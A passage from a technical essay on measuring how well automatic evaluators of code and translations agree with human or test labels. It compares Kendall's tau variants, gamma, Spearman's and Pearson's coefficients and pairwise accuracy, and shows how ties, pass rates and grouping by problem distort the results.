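Gamma, tau-14 and tau-10 all ignore pairs with equal labels. With pass/fail labels, they differ only in how they treat a passing and a failing program that get the same score. Gamma drops the pair, tau-14 counts it as half right, and tau-10 counts it as wrong. The same three treatments gave Qwen3-14B its three accuracy figures. On the same pairs, its gamma is 0.71, its tau-14 is 0.38 and its tau-10 is −0.09. The tau-10 value is worse than chance, even though the judge ranked six times as many pairs correctly as incorrectly when it gave the two programs different scores.

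Counting a tie as half right makes sense because a user who must choose between two programs that the evaluator scores equally can toss a coin and be right half the time. The toss adds no knowledge of the programs, so breaking ties at random shouldn't change a fair measure on average.

We can use evaluator B to check which measures meet this condition. Suppose its developer adds a random number to every score, small enough that every "yes" still scores above every "no". On average, half of the 368 tied mixed pairs become concordant and half become discordant. Tau-14 stays at 0.750 on average, and tau-a and tau-c don't change either. Tau-10 rises from 0.520 to 0.750, while gamma falls from 0.974 to 0.750. Tau-b falls from 0.750 to 0.426, which puts B behind A.

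Deutsch and colleagues found the same effect with real evaluators. MaTESe marks the errors in a translation and adds up their weights, which produces many equal totals. On English-to-German translations from the 2022 contest, breaking its ties at random raised its tau-10 from −0.459 to about 0.15. The tau-10 of GEMBA-GPT-3.5, which prompts a language model for a quality score, rose from −0.344 to about 0.15. That of COMET-22, a neural network whose scores rarely tie, rose by about 0.005.

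Gamma has the opposite fault, because an evaluator can reach a high gamma by giving hard cases the same score. Suppose an evaluator recognises a single passing program, scores it 1 and gives the other 99 programs 0. It has 80 concordant pairs, no discordant pairs and 1,520 tied mixed pairs. Its gamma is 1, the same as A's. Its tau-14 is 0.05, which much better reflects its failure to distinguish among 99 of the 100 programs.

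### The case for crediting correct ties

Deutsch and colleagues objected instead that none of the older coefficients rise when an evaluator correctly gives equal scores to two translations that humans also rated equal. Tau-a includes these pairs in its denominator, while gamma and the contest variants ignore them.

Ties had become a practical problem in translation. Professional translators now mark individual errors and weight them by severity, and a translation without errors scores 0. As translation systems improve, more of their output reaches that score. In the English-to-German data from 2022, 53% of the pairs had equal human scores, and in 40% of all pairs both translations were error-free. Deutsch and colleagues argue that dropping such pairs discards information about which evaluators can recognise equal quality.

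They illustrate the problem with six items that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One evaluator gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it reproduces the tie among the first four items but swaps the last two. A second gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It correctly orders every pair that people scored differently, but it also gives different scores to the four tied items. Counting ties, the first evaluator gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and the second gets nine.

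| Measure | Ties the first four, swaps the last two | Six distinct scores |
|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| gamma, tau-10 and tau-14 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Gamma, tau-10 and tau-14 give the same value to the evaluator with six distinct scores and to one that copies the human scores exactly. Pairwise accuracy is lower for the first, because it is the share of all pairs that an evaluator orders or ties correctly.

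Under pairwise accuracy, a neural network that outputs long decimals would miss nearly every human tie, because it almost never gives two translations exactly the same score. Deutsch and colleagues address this with tie calibration. They compute the gap between the two scores in every pair, try each gap as a threshold, and treat any two scores closer than the threshold as tied. They keep the threshold that gives the highest pairwise accuracy. They choose a separate threshold for each evaluator, using the same data they use to grade it.

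The evaluators' ranking in the 2022 contest depended on the choice of measure. The table shows five of the 18 evaluators that Deutsch and colleagues ranked on English-to-German translation, including a dummy that gives every translation the same score. Metric-X and COMET-22 are neural networks trained to predict human ratings.

| Evaluator | Share of pairs it ties | Rank by tau-b | Rank by tau-10 | Rank by calibrated pairwise accuracy |
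|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Constant score | 100% | 17 | 18 | 18 |

The evaluators with many ties rank at the top under tau-b and near the bottom under tau-10. However, some of MaTESe's success under tau-b came from groups of translations where its coefficient was undefined and therefore left out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues say they know of no way to prove that their own ranking is fairer. They rely on the fact that pairwise accuracy avoids the known faults of the older coefficients.

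### Does the argument carry over to code?

Suppose the six items are programs, and the last two pass while the first four fail. The first evaluator's only mistake was to swap two programs that now have the same label, so the mistake disappears. Both evaluators rank every passing program above every failing one, so both have an AUC of 1. Their pairwise accuracies still differ, at 0.93 and 0.53, but only because of pairs of programs that share a label.

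Whether that difference should count depends on what a shared label means. There is a reasonable case for counting it when a user only wants to know whether a program works, because two working programs then deserve the same answer. BLEU gave very different scores to the two working solutions in Tong and Zhang's example, and a user who accepted everything above 0.5 would have rejected one of them. An evaluator that gives all correct programs about the same score is easier to use, because the user can set one cutoff and rely on it. The programmers in the study by Dibia and colleagues also found nearly all the passing programs useful.

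A tie between two passing programs means only that neither failed a test. One may be faster or easier to read than the other, or may contain a bug that the tests missed. An evaluator that gives the two programs different scores could be detecting a real difference, but pairwise accuracy would count this as an error.

The uneven BLEU scores aren't really a reason to give credit for ties either. They did harm because a broken program scored between the two working ones, and Kendall's tau already counts that as a discordant pair. If every passing program scores above every failing one, some cutoff separates them perfectly, however widely the passing scores are spread. The user still has to find that cutoff, and B has a real advantage there, but nothing is wrong with A's ordering.

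Ties between failing programs are much harder to defend, because the same programmers found some failing programs useful and others not. These pairs largely determine the result whenever most programs fail. Of B's 2,982 correct ties, 2,856 are between two failing programs. In the translation data, by contrast, about three quarters of the human ties were between two error-free translations, the kind of tie for which the argument is strongest.

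Pairwise accuracy could credit ties only between passing programs and leave out every pair where both fail. Of the 1,790 pairs left in the example, A gets 1,600 right, or 89%, and B gets 1,216 + 126 = 1,342 right, or 75%. B's large lead in ordinary pairwise accuracy therefore comes from giving tied scores to pairs of failing programs, and A is ahead again without those pairs.

An evaluator that rejects every program ties all 4,950 pairs, and 3,350 of those ties are correct, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.677. That is more than twice the 0.323 that A scores with a perfect ordering.

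For a yes/no evaluator, pairwise accuracy is close to the square of ordinary accuracy. B judges 92 programs correctly, and any two correct verdicts make a correct pair, which gives 92 × 91 / 2 = 4,186 pairs. Another 12 pairs are correct because B makes the same mistake on both programs. The total is 4,198 out of 4,950, or 0.848, and 0.92 squared is 0.846. So for an evaluator like B, pairwise accuracy adds little to the percentage of correct verdicts, and it has the same weakness when one label is much more common.

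Tie calibration helps A, but the size of the gain depends on how its scores are spaced. Suppose A's scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, with the passing programs at 81 to 100. The best threshold treats scores up to 59 points apart as tied, so a passing program at 90 counts as tied with a failing one at 40. A then gets 3,750 pairs right, a pairwise accuracy of 0.758, and still scores below B.

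Now suppose A puts the same programs in the same order but scores the passing ones between 0.9 and 1 and the failing ones between 0 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 ties every same-label pair and separates every mixed one, which gives A a pairwise accuracy of 1. B's accuracy is 0.848 in both cases. A now beats B even though neither evaluator's ordering has changed, so calibrated pairwise accuracy depends on more than ranking. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a given gap in scores means the same thing anywhere on an evaluator's scale.

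The argument for crediting ties is therefore weak for pass/fail labels. It is strongest when the evaluator is supposed to give a verdict, but then one can compare the verdicts with the labels directly. If the evaluator is supposed to rank programs, pairs with the same label contain no evidence of how well it ranks them.

### Replies from translation research

WMT adopted calibrated pairwise accuracy for individual translations in 2023. The main criticism came from *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024), which argues that calibration favours evaluators with continuous scores because it can adjust their number of ties to match the human data almost exactly. If an evaluator has only a few possible scores, calibration can merge neighbouring scores but can't split existing ties.

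To test this, Perrella and colleagues took two evaluators with discrete scores, MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM, and added random noise too small to reverse the order of any two different scores. The noise adds no information about the translations, so a fair measure should rank the noisy copies no higher than the originals. On Chinese-to-English data with few human ties, the copies did much better. When the team removed all human ties, the noisy GEMBA-MQM ranked second and the original second to last.

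This trick works when human ties are scarce, because the best threshold is then close to zero and the noisy copy keeps almost none of its ties. With pass/fail labels, ties are common in any reasonably large dataset. The share of same-label pairs is about p² + (1 − p)², where p is the pass rate, and this is never less than a half. If B's developer added the same kind of noise, calibration would restore the ties and B would be back at 0.848. With code, the unfairness is instead that A's result depends on the spacing of its scores.

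Choosing the threshold on separate data doesn't fully solve the problem. Deutsch and colleagues found that thresholds carried over fairly well between the 2021 and 2022 contests for English-to-German but not for Chinese-to-English, where the share of tied pairs was 23% in one year and 41% in the other. Perrella and colleagues found that rankings were unstable when the two datasets had different shares of ties, and that continuous evaluators were now at a disadvantage. They still prefer separate data to calibrating on the test set, but they don't claim to have a fair procedure. For code, a threshold chosen on problems with a 20% pass rate could be a poor fit for a dataset where most programs pass.

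Deutsch himself has since criticised pairwise accuracy for ignoring the size of differences. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) object that it counts a trivial disagreement about two similar translations as heavily as confusing a good translation with a terrible one. They compared new rounds of human ratings with the original ratings, assuming that people should agree with each other more than any automatic evaluator agrees with them. On English-to-German data from 2023, pairwise accuracy ranked the two new rounds only fifth and eighth.

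Their alternative compares only translations of the same source text. It takes the difference between the two scores in each pair, then computes an ordinary correlation between the evaluator's differences and the human ones. This method ranked the two rounds of human scoring first and second.

This criticism applies less to pass/fail labels, because the labels in a mixed pair always differ by 1 and those in every other pair by 0. Their method would still use the size of the gaps in the evaluator's scores. It follows from a proof in their paper that, for the candidate programs of a single problem, the method reduces to the ordinary Pearson correlation between scores and labels. Using it would therefore lose the main advantage of rank correlations for code, which is that they ignore differences in scale between evaluators.

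Translation researchers haven't settled on one measure. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a contest for evaluators of translated speech, uses tau-b for individual segments. WMT (2026) added the task closest to code evaluation, in which an evaluator must say whether a translation is free of errors. The human labels have two values, like pass/fail test labels, and the organisers chose the Matthews correlation coefficient, also called phi, over pairwise accuracy.

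When both the score and the label have two values, phi and tau-b are equal. Phi's numerator is the product of the counts of the two kinds of correct verdict minus the product of the counts of the two kinds of mistake. For B this is 16 × 76 − 4 × 4 = 1,200, which is C − D. The denominator is the square root of 20 × 80 × 20 × 80, or 1,600, so B's phi and tau-b are both 0.75. The evaluator that rejects every program, which beat A under pairwise accuracy, has a numerator and denominator of zero, so its phi is undefined and by common convention set to 0.

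## Spearman's coefficient, and the effects of pass rate and score scale

Papers on code evaluators usually report Spearman's coefficient alongside Kendall's. With pass/fail labels and untied scores, a reader can calculate either coefficient from the other, so the two are not separate checks of the evaluator. Both also depend on how many programs pass and how many different scores the evaluator gives. In the running example, these effects are enough to put evaluator B ahead of evaluator A, even though A orders the programs perfectly.

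### Ranking programs that have only two labels

To compute Spearman's coefficient, a researcher ranks the programs by score from 1 (lowest) to n (highest), giving tied programs the average of the ranks they share. The researcher ranks the labels in the same way, then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks.

A's 100 distinct scores have ranks 1 to 100. In the label ranking, the 80 failing programs share places 1 to 80, so each gets the average rank, 40.5, and the 20 passing programs each get 90.5. Pearson's coefficient is the same whether the two label values are 40.5 and 90.5 or 0 and 1, so Spearman's coefficient here is the Pearson correlation between the score ranks and the pass/fail labels.

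Psychologists call a Pearson correlation with one two-valued variable a point-biserial correlation. McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, give a formula for it:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / S × √(p(1 − p))

For Spearman's coefficient, M₁ and M₀ are the average score ranks of the passing and failing programs, S is the standard deviation of all score ranks, and p is the pass rate.

The average ranks depend only on the AUC and the number of programs with each label. A passing program has, on average, n₀ × AUC failing programs below it, and its average place among the passing programs is (n₁ + 1)/2. The same reasoning works for failing programs, so

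M₁ = n₀ × AUC + (n₁ + 1)/2

M₀ = n₁ × (1 − AUC) + (n₀ + 1)/2

M₁ − M₀ = (n/2) × (2 × AUC − 1)

For A, the averages are 90.5 and 40.5, which differ by 50, or n/2. The standard deviation of the ranks 1 to n is √((n² − 1)/12), or about n/√12 when n is large. Putting these into the formula gives

Spearman = (2 × AUC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

Tau-b for untied scores is Somers' D × √(n₁n₀/N), and the number of pairs N is close to n²/2. For large n this becomes

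tau-b = (2 × AUC − 1) × √(2p(1 − p))

Spearman's coefficient divided by Kendall's is √1.5, or about 1.22. The AUC and the pass rate cancel, so the ratio is the same for every evaluator with untied scores, and reporting both coefficients adds no information beyond reporting one. For A, Spearman's coefficient is 0.693 and Kendall's is 0.569.

The exact ratio for n programs is √(1.5n/(n + 1)), which is 1.219 for 100 programs and 1.17 for ten.

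### Ties and yes/no verdicts

The constant comes from how the two coefficients correct for ties. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, write each as an uncorrected coefficient divided by the square root of the product of two corrections, one for each variable. Kendall's correction is the chance that two randomly drawn items have different values. Spearman's is the chance that three randomly drawn items don't all have the same value. For pass/fail labels with pass rate p, these chances are 2p(1 − p) and 3p(1 − p).

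Without correction for ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1.5 times Kendall's when the label has two values. *Modeling Count Data via Copulas* (2020) proves this for a pair of yes/no variables and shows that the uncorrected coefficients then cannot exceed 0.75 for Spearman and 0.5 for Kendall. Correcting for ties in the labels reduces the ratio from 1.5 to √1.5. If the evaluator's scores also have only two values, correcting for ties in them reduces the ratio to 1, so the two coefficients are equal.

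Since tau-b matches phi for a yes/no evaluator, Spearman's coefficient does too. All three are 0.750 for B.

For an evaluator with a few score levels, the ratio falls in between. If the evaluator gives k different scores equally often, the ratio is √(1.5k/(k + 1)), which is 1.06 for three levels, 1.12 for five and 1.17 for ten. In Tong and Zhang's HumanEval results, the ratio is 1.22 for BLEU, 1.04 for ICE-Score and exactly 1 for CodeJudge's yes/no verdicts. The ratio reflects how often an evaluator repeats its scores, not whether those scores are right.

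The ratio of Spearman's coefficient to Kendall's tau-b can't fall below 1 when both cover the same pool of programs. In the JavaScript results in *MATCH*, however, ICE-Score had a Kendall coefficient of 0.540 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.437. These can't be tau-b and Spearman's coefficient for one pool, so *MATCH* must have used another version of tau or combined the results in some other way.

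### When the two coefficients do differ

With pass fractions, the coefficients can give different information, because a label with many values allows both small and large ordering mistakes. Suppose six programs each have a different pass fraction. One evaluator ranks the worst program first but puts the other five in the right order. A second evaluator correctly separates the top three from the bottom three but reverses the order within each group.

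| Evaluator | Pairs in the wrong order | Kendall | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst program ranked first | 5 of 15 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| Order reversed within each half | 6 of 15 | 0.200 | 0.543 |

Kendall's coefficient is higher for the first evaluator because that evaluator gets fewer pairs wrong. Spearman's is higher for the second because it squares the distance between a program's two ranks, so moving one program five places lowers the coefficient more than moving four programs two places each. It makes sense to report both here. If the labels were pass/fail, the two coefficients would always put two evaluators with untied scores in the same order, because both would depend on the same count of concordant and discordant pairs.

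Real pass fractions also contain many ties, usually at zero, which lower the highest correlation an evaluator can reach. If 60% of programs fail every test and the rest all have different pass fractions, an evaluator that orders the programs perfectly and gives each a different score has a tau-b of 0.8 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.885. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025), which studies counts with many zeros, warns that the coefficient's value alone may be misleading for this reason.

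### Pearson's coefficient and the spacing of scores

Pearson's coefficient can also be computed from the scores themselves instead of their ranks. It then depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, which can be useful. If an evaluator scores all passing programs near 1 and all failing ones near 0, the wide gap makes it easy to choose a cutoff, but neither rank coefficient measures that gap.

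The drawback is that the spacing may be an accident of the scale. All three versions of A below put the programs in exactly the same order:

| A's scores | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 1 to 100 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Passing programs between 0.9 and 1, failing ones between 0 and 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.693 |
| Whole numbers from 1 to 99, and 1,000 for the top program | 0.385 | 0.693 |

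In the first row the coefficients agree because the scores already equal their ranks. In the last row, one extreme score nearly halves Pearson's coefficient, even though the program with that score passes and belongs at the top. Extreme values can also raise the coefficient. In an example with graded labels from Deutsch and colleagues, adding one point with a very high score and a very high label brings Pearson's coefficient to 0.99. Such a point can't occur with pass/fail labels, because they can't be extreme.

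Nonlinear rescaling of the scores can also change Pearson's coefficient. A language-model judge might output the probability that a program is correct, or the logarithm of that probability. Both rank the programs identically, but their Pearson correlations with the labels will generally differ. Comparing BLEU, CodeBERTScore and a judge by Pearson's coefficient therefore partly compares the scales of their scores.

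### The highest values a perfect evaluator can reach

Spearman's coefficient and tau-b equal Somers' D multiplied by a factor that depends on the pass rate, so that factor is the highest value an evaluator with untied scores can achieve. The table gives these maximums for large datasets. The last column shows what B would get if it still accepted 80% of passing programs and 5% of failing ones.

| Pass rate | tau-b, perfect ordering | Spearman, perfect ordering | B, either coefficient |
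|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.707 | 0.866 | 0.759 |
| 20% | 0.566 | 0.693 | 0.750 |
| 10% | 0.424 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| 5% | 0.308 | 0.377 | 0.578 |
| 2% | 0.198 | 0.242 | 0.426 |

The maximum values are the same for a pass rate of 90% as for 10%, since they depend on the pass rate p only through p(1 − p).

Denuit, Mesfioui and Trufin (2016), in *Bounds on Concordance-Based Validation Statistics in Regression Models for Binary Responses*, prove that the corresponding limit for tau-a is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive outcomes. The limit is therefore never above 0.5. They conclude that a tau-a above 0.08 can count as large if 5% of outcomes are positive, and one above 0.15 if 10% are. The limits in those cases are 0.095 and 0.18.

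This makes any fixed scale for interpreting the coefficients unreliable. Tong and Zhang write that a coefficient above 0.5 is often interpreted as strong, citing a 1988 textbook by the statistician Jacob Cohen. At a 10% pass rate, an evaluator that scores every passing program above every failing one wouldn't reach 0.5 on tau-b and would only just reach it on Spearman's coefficient.

McGrath and Meyer explain that Cohen also meant his threshold for a different kind of correlation, the biserial, which assumes that a normally distributed quantity lies behind the yes/no variable. They compare the threshold with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A d of 0.8, which Cohen called large, corresponds to a point-biserial correlation of only 0.37 when the groups are equal in size. For the same d, the correlation falls to 0.33 if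 the smaller group makes up 25% of the data and to 0.11 if it makes up 2%.

### Harder benchmarks have lower pass rates

Tong and Zhang found much lower correlations on APPS than on HumanEval for every evaluator they tried. BLEU's tau fell from 0.306 to 0.035, and CodeBLEU's from 0.362 to 0.135. They say the drop is unsurprising because competition problems are hard for people as well as language models. But hard problems also have fewer passing programs, which would lower the coefficients even if the evaluators distinguished passing programs from failing ones equally well on both benchmarks.

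Tong and Zhang show how much harder APPS is by quoting earlier results in which Codex solved 28.81% of HumanEval problems and 0.92% of APPS problems with a single attempt. At those pass rates, the highest possible tau-b for untied scores would be 0.640 on HumanEval and 0.135 on APPS. An evaluator with a Somers' D of 0.5 on both benchmarks would have a tau-b of 0.320 on HumanEval but only 0.068 on APPS, even though it performs equally well on both.

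However, the programs that Tong and Zhang used for APPS must have had a pass rate above 0.92%. CodeJudge judged 68.33% of them correctly, with a phi of 0.354, which is possible only if at least about 7.5% of the programs passed. With a lower pass rate, nearly all of CodeJudge's mistakes would have been false acceptances, and these would have outnumbered the correct acceptances by too much for phi to reach 0.354.

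This gives a rough check on how much of the drop is real. The pass rate may have exaggerated the drop, but it can't explain all of it. At a pass rate of 7.5%, tau-b can reach about 0.37, so BLEU's 0.035 on APPS means a Somers' D of at most 0.09. The maximum is no higher than 0.707 at any pass rate, so BLEU's 0.306 on HumanEval means a Somers' D of at least 0.43. BLEU therefore became much worse at separating passing programs from failing ones. CodeBLEU's Somers' D also fell, from at least 0.51 to at most 0.36, but possibly by much less than its tau values suggest.

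Only about 37 of the 33,395 test programs in APPS-Eval pass the whole enlarged suite, so even a perfect ordering with untied scores would have a tau-b of less than 0.05.

### Why B beats A

The maximum values above apply to evaluators that never give two programs the same score. For evaluators with ties, the general formula is

tau-b = (2 × AUC − 1) × √(n₁n₀ / U)

where U is the number of pairs that the evaluator does not tie. Fewer untied pairs mean a smaller U and a higher tau-b, provided that the AUC stays the same.

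U, the number of pairs with different evaluator scores, is 4,950 for A and 1,600 for B, so the square root of 1,600/U is 0.569 for A and 1 for B. Multiplying Somers' D by this factor gives tau-b. A's perfect Somers' D of 1 becomes a tau-b of 0.569, while B's value stays at 0.750. Spearman's coefficient has a similar correction for tied scores, and it is also higher for B, at 0.750 compared with 0.693 for A.

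B has this lead because it gives only two scores and rates programs as correct about as often as they pass. At a 50% pass rate, A would overtake B on Spearman's coefficient (0.866 against 0.759) but remain behind on tau-b (0.707 against 0.759). In a paper that reported both coefficients, this would seem to be a real disagreement, although the coefficients differ only in how they correct for ties.

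A's developer could raise A's coefficients by rounding its scores. Suppose again that A's scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the passing programs score 81 to 100.

| A's scores after rounding | Somers' D | tau-b | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 1 | 0.569 | 0.693 |
| Five levels of 20 programs | 1 | 0.632 | 0.707 |
| Four levels of 25 programs | 0.938 | 0.612 | 0.671 |
| Two levels, split between 80 and 81 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
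| Two levels, split between 50 and 51 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Rounding to five levels raises both coefficients, even though it only discards information. With four levels, the top one contains five failing programs along with the 20 passing ones. This lowers A's Somers' D, but tau-b is still higher than before rounding. With two levels, A gets 1 if the split falls between the passing and failing programs, and 0.5 if it falls in the middle.

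Deutsch and colleagues saw the same thing with a real translation evaluator, Metric-X. When they sorted its scores into a small number of equal-width bands, its average tau-b rose by a large margin. Some of the gain came from groups, often the hard ones, where rounding made every score equal. Tau-b is undefined for such groups, so they dropped out of the average, as had happened with MaTESe. Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are also undefined when all the scores are equal, so their averages can be inflated in the same way.

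### Possible remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to report the AUC or Somers' D. Neither changes with the pass rate if the evaluator still separates passing and failing programs equally well, and both rank A above B. If a paper reports tau-b for an evaluator with untied scores and also gives the pass rate p, readers can recover Somers' D by dividing tau-b by √(2p(1 − p)).

The drawback is that an evaluator can have a high AUC and still be of little use when passing programs are rare. B's AUC stays at 0.875 even at a 1% pass rate, where only 14% of the programs it accepts are correct. McGrath and Meyer describe a similar case in medicine. Neuropsychological tests separate people with dementia from healthy people by a d of 1.87, which gives a correlation of 0.68 if half the people tested have dementia and 0.30 if 3% do. They regard the lower correlation as informative, since a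 rare condition is harder to pick out, and they don't consider either kind of measure better for all purposes.

An AUC also doesn't show how few passing programs it may be based on. McGrath and Meyer cite a formula for the statistical power lost when groups are unequal, 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is one group's share of the sample. If that share is 5%, the loss is 81%. By this measure, 1,000 programs with 50 passes give about as much power as 190 programs split evenly between passes and failures. A researcher who reports an AUC should therefore give the number of passing and failing programs, or a confidence interval.

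Another remedy is to divide each coefficient by its highest attainable value. Denuit and colleagues recommend comparing a coefficient with its maximum. With untied scores, dividing tau-b or Spearman's coefficient by its maximum gives Somers' D again. With ties, the researcher must choose which maximum to use. Dividing B's 0.750 by 0.569, the maximum for an evaluator with untied scores, gives 1.32, but a share of the maximum cannot exceed 1.

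Using a separate maximum for each evaluator's pattern of scores avoids this, but rewards evaluators that barely distinguish between programs. For example, an evaluator that answers "yes" for one passing program and "no" for the other 99 has a tau-b of 0.20. No evaluator with one "yes" and 99 "no" answers can get a higher tau-b, so dividing by the maximum gives 1. Gamma has the same fault, although Pohle and colleagues prefer it to tau-b because it can always reach 1, which is an advantage when measuring how consistently two variables rise together.

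Researchers can also put all the evaluators on a common scale before comparing them. They could convert every score to a yes or no and compare phi, but they would have to choose a cutoff for each evaluator, and A's two-level results show that this choice can change phi from 0.5 to 1. Choosing the best cutoff on the test data overstates the evaluator's performance, and choosing it on other data requires more labelled programs. Accepting the same number of programs from each evaluator is simpler, but a yes/no evaluator may have no way to pick exactly 20.

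They could instead break every tie at random. B would then fall behind A on Spearman's coefficient (0.520 on average) as well as on tau-b. This removes the reward for coarse scores, but it adds noise, and Somers' D gives the same order directly.

The last option is to hold the pass rate constant, for example by sampling equal numbers of passing and failing programs from every benchmark. A drop between HumanEval and APPS would then not come from a change in the pass rate. But like matched pairs, an evenly split sample loses the natural mix of programs. It can also be small: if 20 of 1,000 programs pass, it keeps only 40. Ties remain a problem too, because a perfect evaluator with untied scores would still have a tau-b of only about 0.71 on an evenly split sample, and B's would still be higher.

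## Correlation within each problem or across all programs

The running example pools all 100 programs, regardless of which problem each one tries to solve. A real dataset contains several programs for each of many problems, and researchers combine them in two ways. They either compute a coefficient for each problem and average the results, which gives a within-problem correlation, or compute one coefficient over all the programs, which gives a pooled correlation. The same evaluator can have a high correlation by one method and a correlation near zero by the other.

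### What each grouping measures

A within-problem correlation shows whether an evaluator can choose among several answers to the same problem, which matters when a coding tool has ten suggestions for one function and can show only one. A pooled correlation shows whether an evaluator can tell working programs from broken ones across all problems. Teams need this if they accept every program scoring above a fixed cutoff, because the same cutoff has to work for easy and hard problems.

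Papers use different names for these two groupings. Zhuo calls them example-level and corpus-level, and reports both for ICE-Score. Which of ICE-Score's two versions has the higher correlation depends on the grouping. Deutsch and colleagues, writing about translation, call the groupings "group-by-item" and "no-grouping".

A pooled correlation barely measures how well an evaluator ranks programs for the same problem, because nearly all of its pairs come from different problems. With 164 problems and 20 programs for each, roughly the size of Zhuo's experiment, only 31,160 of the 5,377,560 pairs of programs (0.6%) share a problem. If an evaluator went from guessing to a perfect ordering within every problem and its other comparisons stayed the same, its pooled AUC would rise by at most about 0.003. The share is even smaller in the English-to-German translation data that Deutsch and colleagues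 used, where about 120,000 of 169 million pairs share a source text.

### An easy problem and a hard one

Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem and ten for a hard one. An evaluator identifies the easy problem and gives all ten programs for it a score of 1 and the other ten a 0.

| | Score | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard problem | 0 | 1 | 9 |

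The 20 programs form 10 × 10 = 100 mixed pairs. The nine passing programs for the easy problem score above the nine failing ones for the hard problem, which makes 81 concordant pairs. One pair is discordant, and the 18 mixed pairs within a problem are ties, which count as half in the AUC. The pooled AUC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, and phi is (9 × 9 − 1 × 1) / 100 = 0.80.

Yet this evaluator can't rank any two answers to the same problem. Its AUC within each problem is 0.5, the same as guessing. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example for answers to exam-style questions.

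A formula from Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, shows where the 0.80 comes from. For Pearson's coefficient, of which phi is a special case,

pooled = b × √(s₁s₂) + w × √((1 − s₁)(1 − s₂))

Here b is the correlation between the problems' average scores and their pass rates, and w is the correlation between programs' scores and labels after subtracting those averages. The weights depend on s₁ and s₂, the shares of the variance in the scores and in the labels that lie between problems. In the example, b is 1 and all the variance in the scores lies between problems, so s₁ is 1. The labels have a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the difference between the pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, so s₂ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. The pooled value is √0.64 = 0.80, with no contribution from w. Tu and colleagues found in simulations that a similar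 formula holds approximately for Spearman's coefficient.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose another evaluator scores the easy problem's programs from 1 to 10, with the failing one lowest, and the hard problem's programs from 11 to 20, with the passing one highest. It orders the programs perfectly within each problem, but 81 of the 100 mixed pairs are discordant, and its pooled AUC is 0.19. A milder version could affect BLEU, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that average BLEU scores on APPS rose as the problems got harder.

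Grouping can change a coefficient's sign. REUSE, one of the translation evaluators that Deutsch and colleagues tested, had a pooled tau-b of 0.057 and a within-source tau-b of −0.074 on the English-to-German data. It ranked translations slightly better than chance across the whole dataset, but slightly worse than chance among translations of the same text.

### Should an evaluator get credit for spotting hard problems?

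The organisers of the 2021 translation contest pooled all translations because they thought that any grouping gave only a partial view. Perrella and colleagues accept that only pooling tests whether an evaluator can judge quality in absolute terms, but they recommend grouping by source text because shortcuts can also raise the pooled correlation. For example, an evaluator might mark down every translation that contains many names. If sentences with many names are harder to translate, this raises its pooled correlation. It has little effect within a group, because all translations of one sentence should contain the same names.

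To measure the effect, Perrella and colleagues trained an evaluator that receives the source text but not the translation. On Chinese-to-English data from 2023, it ranked fourth by pooled Pearson correlation, while GEMBA-MQM, an evaluator based on GPT-4, ranked seventh. When they grouped by source text, the source-only evaluator fell to 14th, in the bottom group, and GEMBA-MQM rose to first.

Dilanni and Deutsch found a similar result on English-to-German data from 2024. A source-only evaluator had a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.262, well above BLEU's 0.149, although its correlation within each source text was zero.

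The equivalent for code would be an evaluator that reads the problem description and ignores the program. Including one as a baseline would show how much of a pooled correlation comes from problem difficulty alone. The baseline matters most for trained evaluators such as CodeScore and MATCH, which, unlike BLEU, could learn from their training labels which kinds of problem models usually fail to solve.

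Grouping doesn't remove every shortcut. Another of Perrella and colleagues' test evaluators saw the translation without its source or a reference. It still ranked 11th when translations were grouped by source text, level with BLEU, presumably because it could detect clumsy writing. A code evaluator that never saw the problem could similarly recognise unfinished functions and syntax errors. Its scores would at least reflect the program itself, but they wouldn't show that it understood the task.

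There is a reasonable case for giving evaluators credit for recognising hard problems. Someone deciding which untested programs to trust should be more suspicious of answers to hard problems, and an evaluator helps by giving those answers lower scores. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues studied language models' certainty on mathematics and science questions, measured by how strongly the models favoured particular next words. For all five models and all four measures of certainty, the scores were better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

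They then used certainty early in an answer to decide how many answers to generate for each question, and certainty near the end to weight the answers in a vote. This method was 79.54% accurate, against 78.71% for a plain vote among 256 answers, and generated only 17.6% as much text. So information about difficulty can be useful even when it can't identify the best answer.

But difficulty depends on the model that writes the programs. If a stronger model solved the hard problem nine times out of ten, as often as the easy one, the pooled AUC of the evaluator that recognises only the easy problem would fall from 0.90 to 0.50, even though the evaluator hadn't changed. A high pooled correlation on old Codex programs could therefore disappear on newer programs. A within-problem correlation doesn't depend on difficulty in this way, although it can still change if the new model makes different kinds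 of mistakes.

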